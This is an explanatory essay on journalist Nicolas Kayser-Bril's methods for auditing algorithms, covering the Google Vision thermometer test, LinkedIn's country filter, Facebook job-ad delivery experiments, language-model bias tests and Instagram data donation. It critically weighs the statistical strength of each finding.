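# Nicolas Kayser-Bril's approach to auditing algorithms as a journalist

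## What can one reporter learn by testing a system or asking for its records?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is a French-German journalist who investigates automated systems, such as software that labels photographs, sorts job applications or watches streets through police cameras. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that examines how such systems affect people, and has worked there since 2019, according to reframetech's short online biography, *Nicolas Kayser-Bril*. His background is in data journalism, reporting that starts from datasets and code. According to AlgorithmWatch's staff profile, *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril*, he taught himself to program, built interactive applications for the newspaper Le Monde, set up the data team at the French news site OWNI, and ran Journalism++, the agency he co-founded, from 2011 to 2017.

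Most of the systems he writes about are closed to outsiders. Google and LinkedIn keep their code and data private, and a reporter has no general right to see either. Public bodies often buy their software from private vendors and publish little about it. With machine learning, even the source code may not show why a program treats two pictures differently, because the software derives its own decision rules from examples and stores them as a mass of numbers.

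An outsider without access to a system's code or internal data can still run a black-box test by feeding it inputs and studying its outputs. A controlled experiment is a stricter version in which the tester changes one thing and holds the rest constant, so that any difference in the results can be traced to that change. Kayser-Bril later ran one with paid job advertisements. An audit is more demanding still, because it requires a systematic examination of a system against a stated question or standard. Where every user sees something different, as on Instagram, a reporter can use data donation, in which volunteers share what the platform shows them. AlgorithmWatch collected these donations through a browser add-on. Public bodies, unlike companies, must answer freedom-of-information requests, which are legal demands for records they hold. AI Automation Lab's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a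 German guide for journalists, covers similar methods under four headings: experiments, technical analysis, legal means and interviews. Kayser-Bril's investigations of 2020 used experiments and many emails to press offices.

### The thermometer test

Google Vision Cloud is a service that labels the pictures customers upload with words such as "tool", and gives each label a confidence score. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, reported that the service had returned "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person.

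Two similar pictures are weak evidence because they can differ in grip, lighting, background and the angle of the thermometer, any of which might change the software's label. A stricter test used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. On 3 April 2020 the service labelled it "gun". It labelled the same photograph "tool" when a lighter overlay covered the skin, as Kayser-Bril recounted in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* (2020).

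If the service gives the same answer when it receives the same file twice, which a tester can check by resubmitting it, only the overlay can have caused the change. One picture is enough to show this. The finding is slightly narrower than "skin colour caused the change", because an overlay also alters the contrast between the hand and the object. Testing a patch in a colour that no skin has would help to separate the two explanations.

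Tracy Frey, then Google's director of product strategy and operations, called the result "unacceptable" and apologised for any harm. She told AlgorithmWatch that the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", had adjusted the confidence scores, and had seen "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone".

The test result and Google's reply can both be true. A service might mistake thermometers for guns at equal rates in hands of every colour and still change its label for this one photograph when the skin is lightened. To find out whether the rates differ, somebody would have to run hundreds of pictures of harmless objects in different hands and count the false "gun" labels for each skin tone. Google's denial is a claim about rates, which one pair of images can't measure, and Frey's quoted remarks include no counts that a reader could check.

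Kayser-Bril later said that Google now shows the "gun" label only when the software is highly certain. Such a change can hide a difference in scores without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software had scored "gun" at 0.7 for the dark hand and 0.4 for the light one, and displayed any label above 0.5. Raising the threshold for "gun" to 0.8 would remove the label from both pictures but leave the 0.3 gap unchanged. A reporter who repeated the test would see matching outputs and could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

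The test cannot show why the software linked dark skin to guns. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral candidate at Delft University of Technology who studied bias in automated systems, told Kayser-Bril that most such false associations probably come from the training data. People label millions of images by hand, often for a few cents per task, and they have good reason to work fast and to give clients what they expect. This is a plausible account of the industry, but nobody outside Google could confirm that it explains the result for this photograph.

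Kayser-Bril returned to the subject after a Berlin lawyer, Roy A., told AlgorithmWatch that his iPhone 8 had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes tests on cartoon characters. Apple's software put two versions of one image under "People", but it also put the version with darker skin under "Animals". Google Vision labeled only the darker version "Mammals", while other labels, including "Human Body", stayed similar. AlgorithmWatch then tried more characters in Google Vision, and in most cases adding a dark overlay to the skin was enough for a human to be labeled as an animal. This is better evidence than the thermometer example because the effect recurred across drawings. But the article gives no figure more exact than "most cases", and results from cartoons may not hold for photographs.

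A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch said that her own children had once appeared under "Animal", so Apple's labels were already erratic. Kayser-Bril also concluded, from what he calls a cursory search of Google Images, that "Mammal" was a label for animals only. But *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, by Barlas, Krahn and colleagues, reports that Google has applied it to people. In August 2021 they repeated a 2018 audit, running 597 standardised portraits of real people through five commercial labelling services, and found that Google had begun to return "mammal" for some of them and had stopped returning "person". The paper does not break down the "mammal" results by race. The label alone therefore does not prove that the software classified someone as an animal, though the different results for the light and the dark cartoon still need explaining.

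Frey again called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating. Apple did not answer. Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced training data, racist tagging and models that engineers had not optimised for fairness as possible causes, and concedes that nobody can tell which are responsible without an independent audit. He ends by calling the labels a continuation of two centuries of institutional racism rather than a mere bug. This is a persuasive explanation of why the label is so offensive, but he claims more about the software than his tests show.

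He has a stronger case on the quality of the repairs. In 2015 Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas", and Google responded by blocking the label, even for pictures of gorillas. The block was still in place eight years later, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Hiding an offensive label is quick, but it also removes the output that an outside tester would have used to check whether the underlying system had changed.

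### A fixed rule at LinkedIn

LinkedIn sells recruiters a subscription tool through which candidates can apply for jobs. In *LinkedIn automatically rates “out-of-country” candidates as “not fit” in job applications*, Kayser-Bril reported that, by default, the tool rated candidates "not a fit" if the country on their profile did not match the country of the job, and moved their applications to something like a spam folder. Recruiters received no notice of the feature and had to find it on their settings page to turn it off. Candidates never learned why they had failed. Kayser-Bril tried the tool with a test candidate from Germany who was qualified for a job in France, and it rated him "not a fit".

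One candidate is as small a sample as one photograph, but here it supports a much stronger conclusion. The feature was a plain "if" statement with no machine learning, and the settings page showed that it existed. Such a rule gives the same answer every time its condition holds, so a single trial confirms how it works. The cause is also known, which it never was in the thermometer case.

The number of people affected remained unknown. LinkedIn listed 938,000 open positions in Germany on 27 August, close to the 946,000 at the official employment agency, but many of the listings sent applicants to other websites, where the rule may not have applied. Kayser-Bril asked the company how many EU nationals it had rejected automatically for jobs inside the EU, but it did not say.

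It is harder to establish whether the feature was legal than how it worked. Regulation 492/2011 gives citizens of one EU country the right to take up work in another with the same priority as its own nationals. It also entitles them to the same assistance from employment offices, and a spokesperson for the European Labour Authority, an EU agency, told Kayser-Bril that this principle covers other recruitment platforms too. He concluded that the feature sounded illegal, though he noted that he is not a lawyer. But the feature sorted people by residence, regardless of nationality, so a French citizen living in Berlin would have landed in the same folder as a German living there.

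He raised the matter with six national and European agencies, and none of them acted. The Labour Authority referred him to national bodies. Germany's office for the equal treatment of EU workers replied that discrimination would be hard to define in this case, since companies may choose whom they hire. The German anti-discrimination agency pointed out that the law it applies does not list place of residence. The labour ministry treated the matter as only a question of personal data. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights mentioned forthcoming legislation on artificial intelligence, which was irrelevant because the code in question was an "if" statement.

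LinkedIn announced that it was changing how some location features worked for customers posting jobs in the EU. Kayser-Bril wondered in print whether his questions had achieved more than several dozen agencies had. The timing supports the idea, but the company did not attribute the change to his questions, and he did not know when it would take effect.

### Asking the police

A reporter can test LinkedIn by opening an account or Google by uploading a picture, but nobody can do the same with a police force's camera system. For his April 2020 survey, Kayser-Bril therefore had to rely on asking. He found at least 11 local police forces in Europe that used computer vision, software that interprets images, on surveillance footage. In Warsaw, Mannheim, Toulouse and Kortrijk, among other places, the systems were meant to flag anything from driving in a bus lane to theft, assault or the gathering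 of an aggressive group.

AlgorithmWatch asked the vendors what data they had used to train their software and how they ensured that it did not discriminate. BriefCam, whose customers ranged from Warsaw to Roubaix in northern France, answered that its software could not discriminate because skin tone was not one of its variables. Kayser-Bril correctly calls this a common misconception, since learning software finds patterns that nobody specified. For example, Google Translate rendered "they are doctors" in German with a masculine noun and "they are nurses" with a feminine one, though no programmer had programmed it to consider gender. BriefCam also said that its training data covered several genders, ages and races "without minority bias", but declined to provide evidence.

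A spokesman for Fraunhofer IOSB, the German research institute behind the Mannheim system, gave a better answer. He said the software modelled bodies in three dimensions and analysed their movements, so skin tone played no part. A program that receives only body shapes cannot learn from skin tone. But an earlier step must extract those shapes from the video, and people move differently with age or disability. The institute gave no details of its training data, so outsiders could not investigate further. In Etterbeek, a Brussels municipality that used computer vision to catch people dumping rubbish, a spokesperson denied that the system took any individual trait into account and also gave no information on the data. Avigilon declined to comment, and three other companies did not reply to repeated emails.

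Polish authorities told AlgorithmWatch that any information on the subject was "confidential". The details were in an article in Police Magazine, the Polish police's internal publication, which anyone could read online. Finding it required no technical skill. An organisation whose press office refuses to give details of a system may have publicised them elsewhere.

The survey established that the systems existed and that none of the vendors or cities contacted had audited them for equal treatment. It did not find discrimination, and Kayser-Bril wrote that the extent of discrimination is unknown. The "high risks" in his headline rest on an analogy with products such as Google Vision, which label still pictures, a different task from that of the surveyed systems. The analogy is a good reason to demand an audit but cannot replace one.

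Kayser-Bril also surveyed 25 EU member states, with reporting from three colleagues, for *At least 11 police forces use face recognition in the EU*, which he updated in June 2020. He counted at least eleven states with a police force that used software to identify people by their faces. The Finnish and Croatian police treated the name of their supplier as classified, and a spokesperson for the Lithuanian police would not tell him whether they used the technology.

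### Demanding records

A freedom-of-information request legally requires a public body to release a record or give a ground for withholding it, while questions to a press office carry no legal force. Neither police article mentions such a request, and there appears to be no documented case of Kayser-Bril obtaining records about an algorithm this way, so the method has to be judged from other people's work. Such requests are routine in the United States, where every state and the federal government have a public-records law. Reporters there have used these laws as their main way to learn about government algorithms, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023). The method has also spread to research, particularly on surveillance. In *Administrative transparency versus opaque surveillance policies*, Bocquet, de Buisseret Hardy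 and colleagues (2025) treat systematic requests as a way of collecting data.

A good records request is specific. Amnesty International's *Template Request for Information on the [X] Algorithm(s) Decision Making System* (2025) asks for the technical design, source code, procurement documents and officials' emails about the system, and demands a detailed written justification for anything refused.

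The fullest European example comes from Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated the software welfare offices use to look for fraud. Its team filed more than a hundred requests in eight countries. Its account, Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), ranks the records by how hard they were to get. Caseworker handbooks and privacy assessments were easy, source code and the trained model were hard, and training data was hardest. Some agencies sent documentation without code, and others did the reverse.

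Rotterdam was the most open of them, but getting its records still took a year. The city released its source code early on but withheld the model file, which calculates each person's risk score. It cited an exemption for records whose release would hamper the detection of offences, arguing that fraudsters who saw the model could game it. Lighthouse replied that the most influential variable was age, which nobody can change. At the appeal hearing in September 2022, the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Rotterdam released the file to the reporters days later. They believe they would never have received it without the private negotiations they conducted alongside the formal procedure. They received the training data by accident, inside another file.

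Because the team had the model, they could change one characteristic of a welfare recipient, see the new score, and repeat this for as many profiles as they liked, which Kayser-Bril could not do with Google Vision. They found discrimination by ethnicity and gender, with especially high scores for single mothers of migrant background, and could show which variables produced it. Requests elsewhere yielded much less. Lighthouse had weaker technical access to the algorithms used by Spain's social services, so its reporters wrote instead about the caseworkers who used them.

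## How did he run controlled experiments on job advertisements and language models?

An employer who buys an ad on Facebook chooses an audience, for example all adults in Germany. Facebook then picks which members of that audience see the ad, a step known as ad delivery. Advertisers don't control this step and see only totals, such as how many men and women the ad reached. In 2020, Kayser-Bril bought job ads to measure ad delivery.

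### How Facebook picks who sees an ad

Whenever Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook ranks ads by a "total value" that combines the bid, an estimate of how likely users are to act on the ad, and a score for its quality and relevance, according to company documentation quoted in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). If the advertiser asks for clicks, Facebook looks for people it expects to click.

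Small differences in these predictions can have large effects. Suppose an employer offers one euro per click for a truck-driving job, and the software predicts a 1.2% chance that one man will click and a 0.8% chance that one woman will. In a simplified auction that multiplies the bid by the prediction, the ad is worth 1.2 cents for him and 0.8 cents for her. If the best rival ad is worth one cent for both, he sees the job and she doesn't. Over thousands of similar users, this gap would produce an almost entirely male audience. Real auctions are messier because the rival ads differ from user to user.

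The advertiser's budget also affects who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach and low-budget campaigns lose the auctions for their attention. Even a gender-neutral ad therefore won't necessarily reach equal numbers of men and women.

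### Six jobs in five countries

Kayser-Bril had read about the American experiment and saw that he could repeat it in Europe. He worked with Moritz Zajonz, a German data journalist. They had a budget of 1,200 euros from Journalismfund.eu and did not need all of it, as he told Vanessa Fillis in *There are still many questions that are not answered*. They advertised on both Facebook and Google for machine learning developers, truck drivers, hairdressers, child care workers, legal counsels and nurses in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. Kayser-Bril thought it unethical to advertise fake jobs, so the ads linked to search results for real vacancies on the job site Indeed. The ads were shown about 300,000 times and received a few thousand clicks.

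The ads were targeted only by geographical area, which the platforms require. Every ad used the masculine form of the occupation and a picture related to the job.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, the article that presented the results, judged the ads by whether they reached roughly the same audience as one another, not by whether each reached men and women equally. This is the right comparison because more men than women may be online at a given hour, or women may be more expensive to reach that day. Ads that run at the same time in the same country face the same conditions, so a large difference between their audiences must come mainly from the ads themselves.

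In Germany, Facebook showed the truck driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women, an audience that was 92.6% male. The child care ad ran at the same time and reached 258 men and 6,456 women, an audience that was 3.8% male. The gap is almost 89 percentage points. Sampling error for audiences of this size is less than plus or minus one point, and the budget effect in the American study was only about ten points. The child care ad reached few men even though its text used the masculine form.

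The test does not show whether Facebook exaggerated an imbalance that already existed among job seekers. Kayser-Bril told Fillis that he had picked occupations stereotypically associated with one gender and avoided those, such as midwifery, that are in fact almost all female. But he did not compare the ads' audiences with the people who hold or want these jobs. He could have made this comparison by advertising two jobs that need the same qualifications but whose current staff differ in gender, and checking whether the ads' audiences differed in the same way.

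The German ads differed in occupation, wording and picture, so their results couldn't show which of these affected the gender split of the audience. In a follow-up in France, all the ads linked to the same page of truck driver jobs, but their wording or picture varied. One version used a gender-inclusive form of the French word for driver, *chauffeur·se*, and another used only the feminine *chauffeuse*. A third replaced the picture of a truck with one of a country road, and a fourth showed cosmetics. AlgorithmWatch compared the gender split of each version and concluded that Facebook relied mostly on the images.

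Kayser-Bril and Zajonz also downloaded the figures at several points while the ads were running. The difference between men and women was already large at the start, so he inferred that Facebook had chosen the audience before anyone reacted to the ad, rather than showing it to everyone and then following the clicks. The inference depends on how early they took the first reading, since a system that learns quickly could have adjusted within the first few hundred impressions. It also concerns only reactions to that ad. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the American researchers, told AlgorithmWatch that Facebook was certainly learning from past data. Its predictions probably came from how users had responded to similar ads.

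### What the American study adds

Ali and colleagues had far more money, over $8,500, and used it to rule out explanations that the European test left open. They ran several copies of the same ad to see how much delivery varied by itself, and collected figures every two minutes. An ad with a stereotypically male headline and text but a stereotypically female picture went to women at the same rate as an ad that was stereotypically female throughout, which supports the French result.

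They also made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square while the file kept all the image data. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Viewers could not have reacted to it, so software must have classified the image and used the result to choose the audience. This is much better evidence for an early automated decision than Kayser-Bril's first readings, though his results fit that explanation well.

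The American study also measured race, which Facebook does not report to advertisers. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build audiences in which white voters came from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They could then use Facebook's breakdown by region to estimate the racial makeup of each ad's audience. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male in the most extreme case, and their ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

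Kayser-Bril could not repeat this part because the method needs a public register that records race, and none of his five countries publishes one. Sapiezynski saw no reason why Facebook would use a different mechanism in Europe, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Suspended ads and capped bids

The budget allowed each European ad to run for only a few hours. In Spain, Facebook suspended all the ads after a few hours as a "get rich quick scheme". In Poland, it stopped two because it classed them as concerning "social issues, elections or politics". A tester who buys ads depends on the company being tested to keep them running, and these suspensions removed much of the evidence from two of the five countries.

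On Google, the gap between the most male and the most female audience never exceeded 20 percentage points and followed no consistent pattern. In Germany, the ad Google showed most to women was the one for truck drivers. But Google did not let the team place uncapped bids, in which the platform decides how much to offer for each click, so they had to set a maximum by hand. The results therefore cannot show that Google discriminates less than Facebook.

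Kayser-Bril told Fillis that the cap "probably explains" the difference. He could have tested this at least partly on Facebook, which also lets advertisers set a maximum bid, according to Ali and colleagues. If the German gap had shrunk under a cap, that would have supported his explanation.

Google did not answer AlgorithmWatch's questions. A few days after receiving them, it suspended the team's advertiser account for circumventing its systems, which AlgorithmWatch denies doing. Facebook called Kayser-Bril and asked for all the data and the names of the journalists working with him. He refused, and Facebook never answered the questions.

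### Rulings against Meta in the Netherlands and France

The lawyers AlgorithmWatch consulted agreed that Facebook's ad delivery amounted to indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. A victim, such as a female truck driver, would have struggled to prove it because she cannot know which job ads Facebook never showed her. An outside experiment can supply that evidence, and two equality bodies later accepted such an experiment as evidence.

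The experiment they accepted came from Global Witness, a British campaign group, not from Kayser-Bril. The group had first tested ads in the United Kingdom, where men were 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and women were 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. It repeated the test in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Its method was close to his, with real vacancies from Indeed, but it used gender-neutral pictures and wording and ran the ads for about a week, as a lawyer for the complainants explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026).

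AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch has drawn advice for employers from the 2020 experiment. In *Automatically rejected?*, Moira Daviet tells them to avoid stereotypical images and language in job ads. This may reduce the skew, but Global Witness still found a large skew with neutral pictures.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the reasoning. The experiment created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute and did not. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. An outsider's black-box test was therefore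 enough to require an explanation from Meta, without anyone having to show how the software worked inside.

Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of its algorithm, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Kayser-Bril could not have established this from his figures, because software that used only hobbies or browsing habits might have produced the same split. The complainants won only in part, because the institute found no discrimination by age, although the ads had reached some age groups more than others. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

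France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It gave Meta three months to make the display of job ads non-discriminatory. Meta replied that it disagreed and was "assessing our options", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Neither body can impose a fine. In October 2026, Anadolu Ajansı reported the French deadline but did not mention any change Meta had made in response.

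After settling lawsuits in the United States, Meta stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode, and it later extended the ban to Canada and the EU. The ban does not address what Kayser-Bril measured, because his ads had no gender targeting and Facebook still sent them to very different audiences. A separate settlement with the US Justice Department required a new system to counter discrimination in the delivery itself, but only for housing ads.

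### Measuring language models

Facebook counts the men and women who see each ad, which gave Kayser-Bril a ready-made measurement for his 2020 experiment. He had no equivalent in his later work on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in their training data. He first encountered this problem when he used a model to take measurements.

In *How Not to*, Kayser-Bril (2024) describes an attempt to study how European newspapers write about AI. His team downloaded over 30,000 articles published between 2013 and 2023 by nine outlets in English, Spanish and French. They wanted ChatGPT 3.5 to separate articles about the proven abilities and risks of AI from those about a future machine that outperforms humans at everything, and they labelled 150 articles by hand to guide it. The two categories did not cover all the articles, so the team added four more, for subjects such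 as legislation and work. The model then made more mistakes on the original two.

The labels were "fairly accurate", he writes, but not accurate enough to draw conclusions from. Suppose, for example, that 5% of 30,000 articles, or 1,500, are about futuristic AI, and that the model labels nine in ten articles of either kind correctly. It would find 1,350 of the 1,500, but it would also wrongly flag 2,850 of the other 28,500. The team would report that 14% of the coverage was futuristic, nearly three times the true share, and about two thirds of the flagged articles would be mistakes. If the model also made more errors in Spanish than in French, the team could mistake those errors for a difference between newspapers.

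Kayser-Bril mostly blames the data and the labels. The database he had paid for delivered duplicates, irrelevant articles and files that mixed the text with other information. The labels were hard to define, since some articles described the end of humanity and then called it unlikely. The team also could not tell why the model had chosen a label, even after asking it to highlight the most telling sentences. They abandoned the analysis. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, and a current one would probably do better, but a reporter would still need hand-labelled articles to measure how often it was wrong.

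His next experiment avoided judgements about meaning. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked models from OpenAI, xAI and Google for 200 dates in world history. A computer can match events by date even when their descriptions share few words, as with "Enola Gay takes off for Hiroshima" and "First successful atomic bomb used in warfare". He collected about 300 lists with over 70,000 events. All but one of the lists had the wrong number of entries, from 49 to 850, and one OpenAI list included the expansion of a Mars colony in 2045.

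Two ChatGPT lists had on average 18 events in common out of 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14. By this measure, switching companies changed the answer only a little more than asking ChatGPT again did. He collected no lists from people, so his experiment can't show whether the models' answers are more alike than people's would be. Emily Wenger, a Duke University professor whom he interviewed, had compared models with people in a separate study and found that people's responses varied much more.

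Kayser-Bril found the omissions more striking than the overlap. The lists mentioned the fall of Rome in 476 hundreds of times but never mentioned the fall of Angkor in 1431. He attributes this to the worldview of Californian programmers, but the experiment can't separate their influence from that of the models' training texts.

### Ranking cities by intelligence

In *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, published on 20 February 2026, Kayser-Bril (2026) tested four language models for geographic prejudice. He used Google's Gemma 3, a model from the French company Mistral, and two from public research groups, the French Lucie and the Polish PLLuM. All four are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained models and run them.

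Models tend to refuse to say where people are most intelligent. Following a method from an academic paper, he asked them to compare two cities instead: "In which city are people more intelligent, Paris or Berlin?" He asked each model about each pair twice, and a city gained or lost a point only if both answers named the same city. This rule works best if the second question reverses the order of the cities, because a model that always picks the first name will then give a different answer each time. Twenty cities would make 190 pairs, or 380 questions for each model.

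Stockholm and Vienna ranked at or near the top in all four models, and Sofia, Marseille and Naples ranked at the bottom. The French models did not favour Paris, and the Polish one did not favour Warsaw. The correlations between the models' results ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Kayser-Bril concludes that the models "do not differ much". That description fits a correlation of 0.77 better than one of 0.47, at which one model's scores account for only about 22% of the variation in another's.

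His best idea was to check the ranking with other questions. If a model associates Stockholm with intelligence, it should rank Stockholm near the bottom when asked which city has the most stupid people. Only Gemma 3's two lists ran in opposite directions. Lucie and PLLuM seemed to put Vienna or Stockholm first in almost any category, and all four models ranked cities by which was the "applestogliggogistest", a word he had made up. For Lucie and PLLuM, the original ranking may therefore reflect a general tendency to choose certain names rather than a link to intelligence. Only Gemma 3's answers are good evidence of a specific prejudice.

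Kayser-Bril is concerned that companies and public offices use such models to rank CVs or grant proposals. He says real effects are "plausible" but hard to quantify. His test did not include a CV. AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) describes a study that came closer to a controlled experiment. Researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5, the same content in Standard German and in one of seven dialects, so that only the language variety changed. They found that the models associated dialects with negative traits.

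Open weights give a tester advantages that Kayser-Bril never had with Facebook. Repeating an ad costs money, and the company can suspend the account or change the system between runs, as Google changed its image labels after the thermometer test. A downloaded model doesn't change, so another reporter can ask it the same questions years later. The tester can also read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. A points system doesn't capture this, because a city that wins every comparison narrowly gets the same score as one that wins by a wide margin.

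However, a firm that sorts job applications may add its own instructions and filters to the model or train it further, and a reporter who tests only the bare model would miss the effects of these changes. To find out whether an applicant from Naples is worse off, someone would have to send the finished product the same CV many times, changing only the city.

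## What did volunteers' data show about Instagram, and how strong was the evidence?

Since early 2016, Instagram has ordered each user's newsfeed by predicting what that person will care about most, so two people who follow the same accounts can see different posts. A reporter who opens a test account learns only what Instagram shows to that account. Instagram also offered researchers no interface for collecting data and did not respond to their requests, according to *Help AlgorithmWatch map Instagram's political impact*, an interview with Kayser-Bril on the website of SIDN, the Dutch internet registry. His team therefore asked users to share their feeds.

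### How the add-on worked

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Help us unveil the secrets of Instagram's algorithm*, a volunteer installed the add-on in a desktop browser and followed three accounts that the team had chosen. At regular intervals, the add-on opened Instagram in a new window and read the posts at the top of the feed, usually twelve. If a post came from a monitored account, the add-on sent a record to AlgorithmWatch's database. Each record counted as one encounter, so a post that stayed at the top through five checks produced five encounters. The team separately collected the monitored accounts' posts and could then compare them with what volunteers saw.

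The add-on did not work on phones, although Instagram is mainly a phone app, and it did not collect Stories, the posts that vanish after 24 hours. Kayser-Bril told SIDN that he did not know whether the desktop version ranked posts the same way as the app.

AlgorithmWatch also invited people who had never used Instagram to open an account for the experiment. A new account has no history of likes, which helps to separate how Instagram ranks posts in general from how it personalizes them for one user. But if the account follows only three others, Instagram has few posts to show, and most of them may appear regardless of how it ranks them.

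### The swimwear study

In *Undress or fail*, published in June 2020, Kayser-Bril reported that Instagram prioritised pictures of scantily dressed people. The European Data Journalism Network, which took part in the project, lists Judith Duportail, Kira Schacht and Édouard Richard as his co-authors. They monitored 37 people from 12 countries who used Instagram to advertise brands or find customers, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion and beauty. Between February and May, these creators published 1,737 posts. A computer program recognised women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 362 of them (21%). Such posts made up 30% of the posts from these accounts that appeared in the feeds of 26 volunteers. Posts showing food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear.

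Schacht (2020), in a methods paper also called *Undress or fail*, gives slightly different counts.

| | Kayser-Bril's article | Schacht's methods paper |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who sent data | 26 | 26 (of 31 recruited) |
| Monitored accounts | 37 | 41 |
| Posts | 1,737 | 1,831 |
| Photos | 2,400 | 2,886 |
| Increase for revealing pictures of women | 54% | 56% |
| Increase for revealing pictures of men | 28% | 35% |

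Neither document explains the discrepancy, which is too small to change the conclusion. The calculations that follow use Schacht's figures because only she gives the raw numbers behind the percentages.

Schacht divided the share of encounters that included a certain kind of picture by the share of published posts that did. A result of 1 means that such pictures were as common among encounters as among posts. Google's image-labelling service detected female nudity, meaning labels such as "Bikini" or "Lingerie", in 244 of 1,831 posts, or 13.3%. Those posts accounted for 609 of 2,924 encounters, or 20.8%. Dividing 20.8 by 13.3 gives 1.56, hence the 56% increase. Volunteers encountered each post with such a picture 2.5 times on average, and each of the other posts about 1.5 times.

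She had set out to test the hypothesis that showing skin helped women but not men. The ratio for men was 1.35, which contradicted the second half.

Kayser-Bril later described the result too strongly. He told SIDN that a picture of a woman in a bikini was 54% more likely to appear than one "of the same woman fully clothed". The study pooled all the creators' posts rather than comparing pictures of the same woman, so the clothed pictures came partly from other people, and many of the remaining posts may have shown no person.

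### Why the significance test overstates the evidence

According to the article, the results are statistically significant. Schacht used a one-sided two-proportions z-test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if revealing posts actually made up no larger a share of encounters than of published posts. She set the significance threshold at 5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.64 standard errors. The gap for female nudity is 7.5 percentage points, or about 6.6 standard errors.

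This calculation treats the 2,924 encounters as independent observations, but the add-on logged the same posts repeatedly. The full dataset of 3,177 encounters involved only 549 different posts, so each appeared almost six times on average. A large share of the donations also came from very few volunteers. If one of them loved fitness pictures and kept the browser open all day, that person's taste could influence hundreds of the recorded encounters.

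If the encounters carried only as much information as 549 independent ones, the gap for women would still be about 4.3 standard errors, but the gap for men would shrink from about 3 to 1.9, just above the limit. If they carried only as much information as 26, one for each volunteer, the gap for women would be about 1.1 standard errors and would fail the test. The right number is probably somewhere between 26 and 549, but it can't be worked out from the published totals.

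Schacht counted repeats because a post that keeps returning to the top of a feed has more chances to win a like. That makes encounters a sensible measure of visibility, but one person seeing the same post ten times does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence about how Instagram treats everyone.

### Two accounts and a misleading ratio

Pooling the accounts creates another problem, which more encounters would not solve. Suppose two creators, Anna and Ben, publish 100 posts each. Half of Anna's posts show swimwear and none of Ben's do, so the published share is 25%. The most active volunteers happen to follow Anna, and 900 out of 1,000 encounters are with her posts. If Instagram's ranking does not depend on what the pictures show, about 450 of those 900 encounters will be with swimwear posts. That is 45% of all encounters, or 1.8 times the published share. This ratio is higher than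 any the study found, even though the ranking in the example does not favor swimwear.

Schacht's figures rule out one version of this problem, that the overall increase arose because volunteers saw more posts by women. She also measured "racy" pictures, a broader category that Google's service rates separately. They made up 42.1% of female creators' posts but 51.7% of volunteers' encounters with those creators' posts. For male creators, the share rose from 26.5% to 36.6%. The problem could still arise among creators of the same gender, because two women's accounts can differ as much as Anna's and Ben's.

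Schacht knew that a few volunteers might have followed accounts with an unusual amount of bare skin, so she repeated the analysis for each volunteer with more than 30 donations, comparing what that person saw with what the accounts in their own feed had published. This is an improvement, because a volunteer who follows only an account that posts a lot of swimwear no longer distorts the result for everyone else. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because someone who also follows other accounts but prefers that one will see more of its posts, including the swimwear.

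About a third of these volunteers did not show the pattern. Kayser-Bril's article calls them "a small minority", and Schacht's summary says the effect appeared in "most, if not all" of the volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with a third not showing it. If Instagram had no preference and each volunteer were equally likely to fall on either side, 17 or more of the 26 would show the pattern about 8% of the time. That is suggestive evidence, but far weaker than 6.6 standard errors. However, a simple count ignores the size of the differences, and Schacht notes that the large ones usually favoured nudity.

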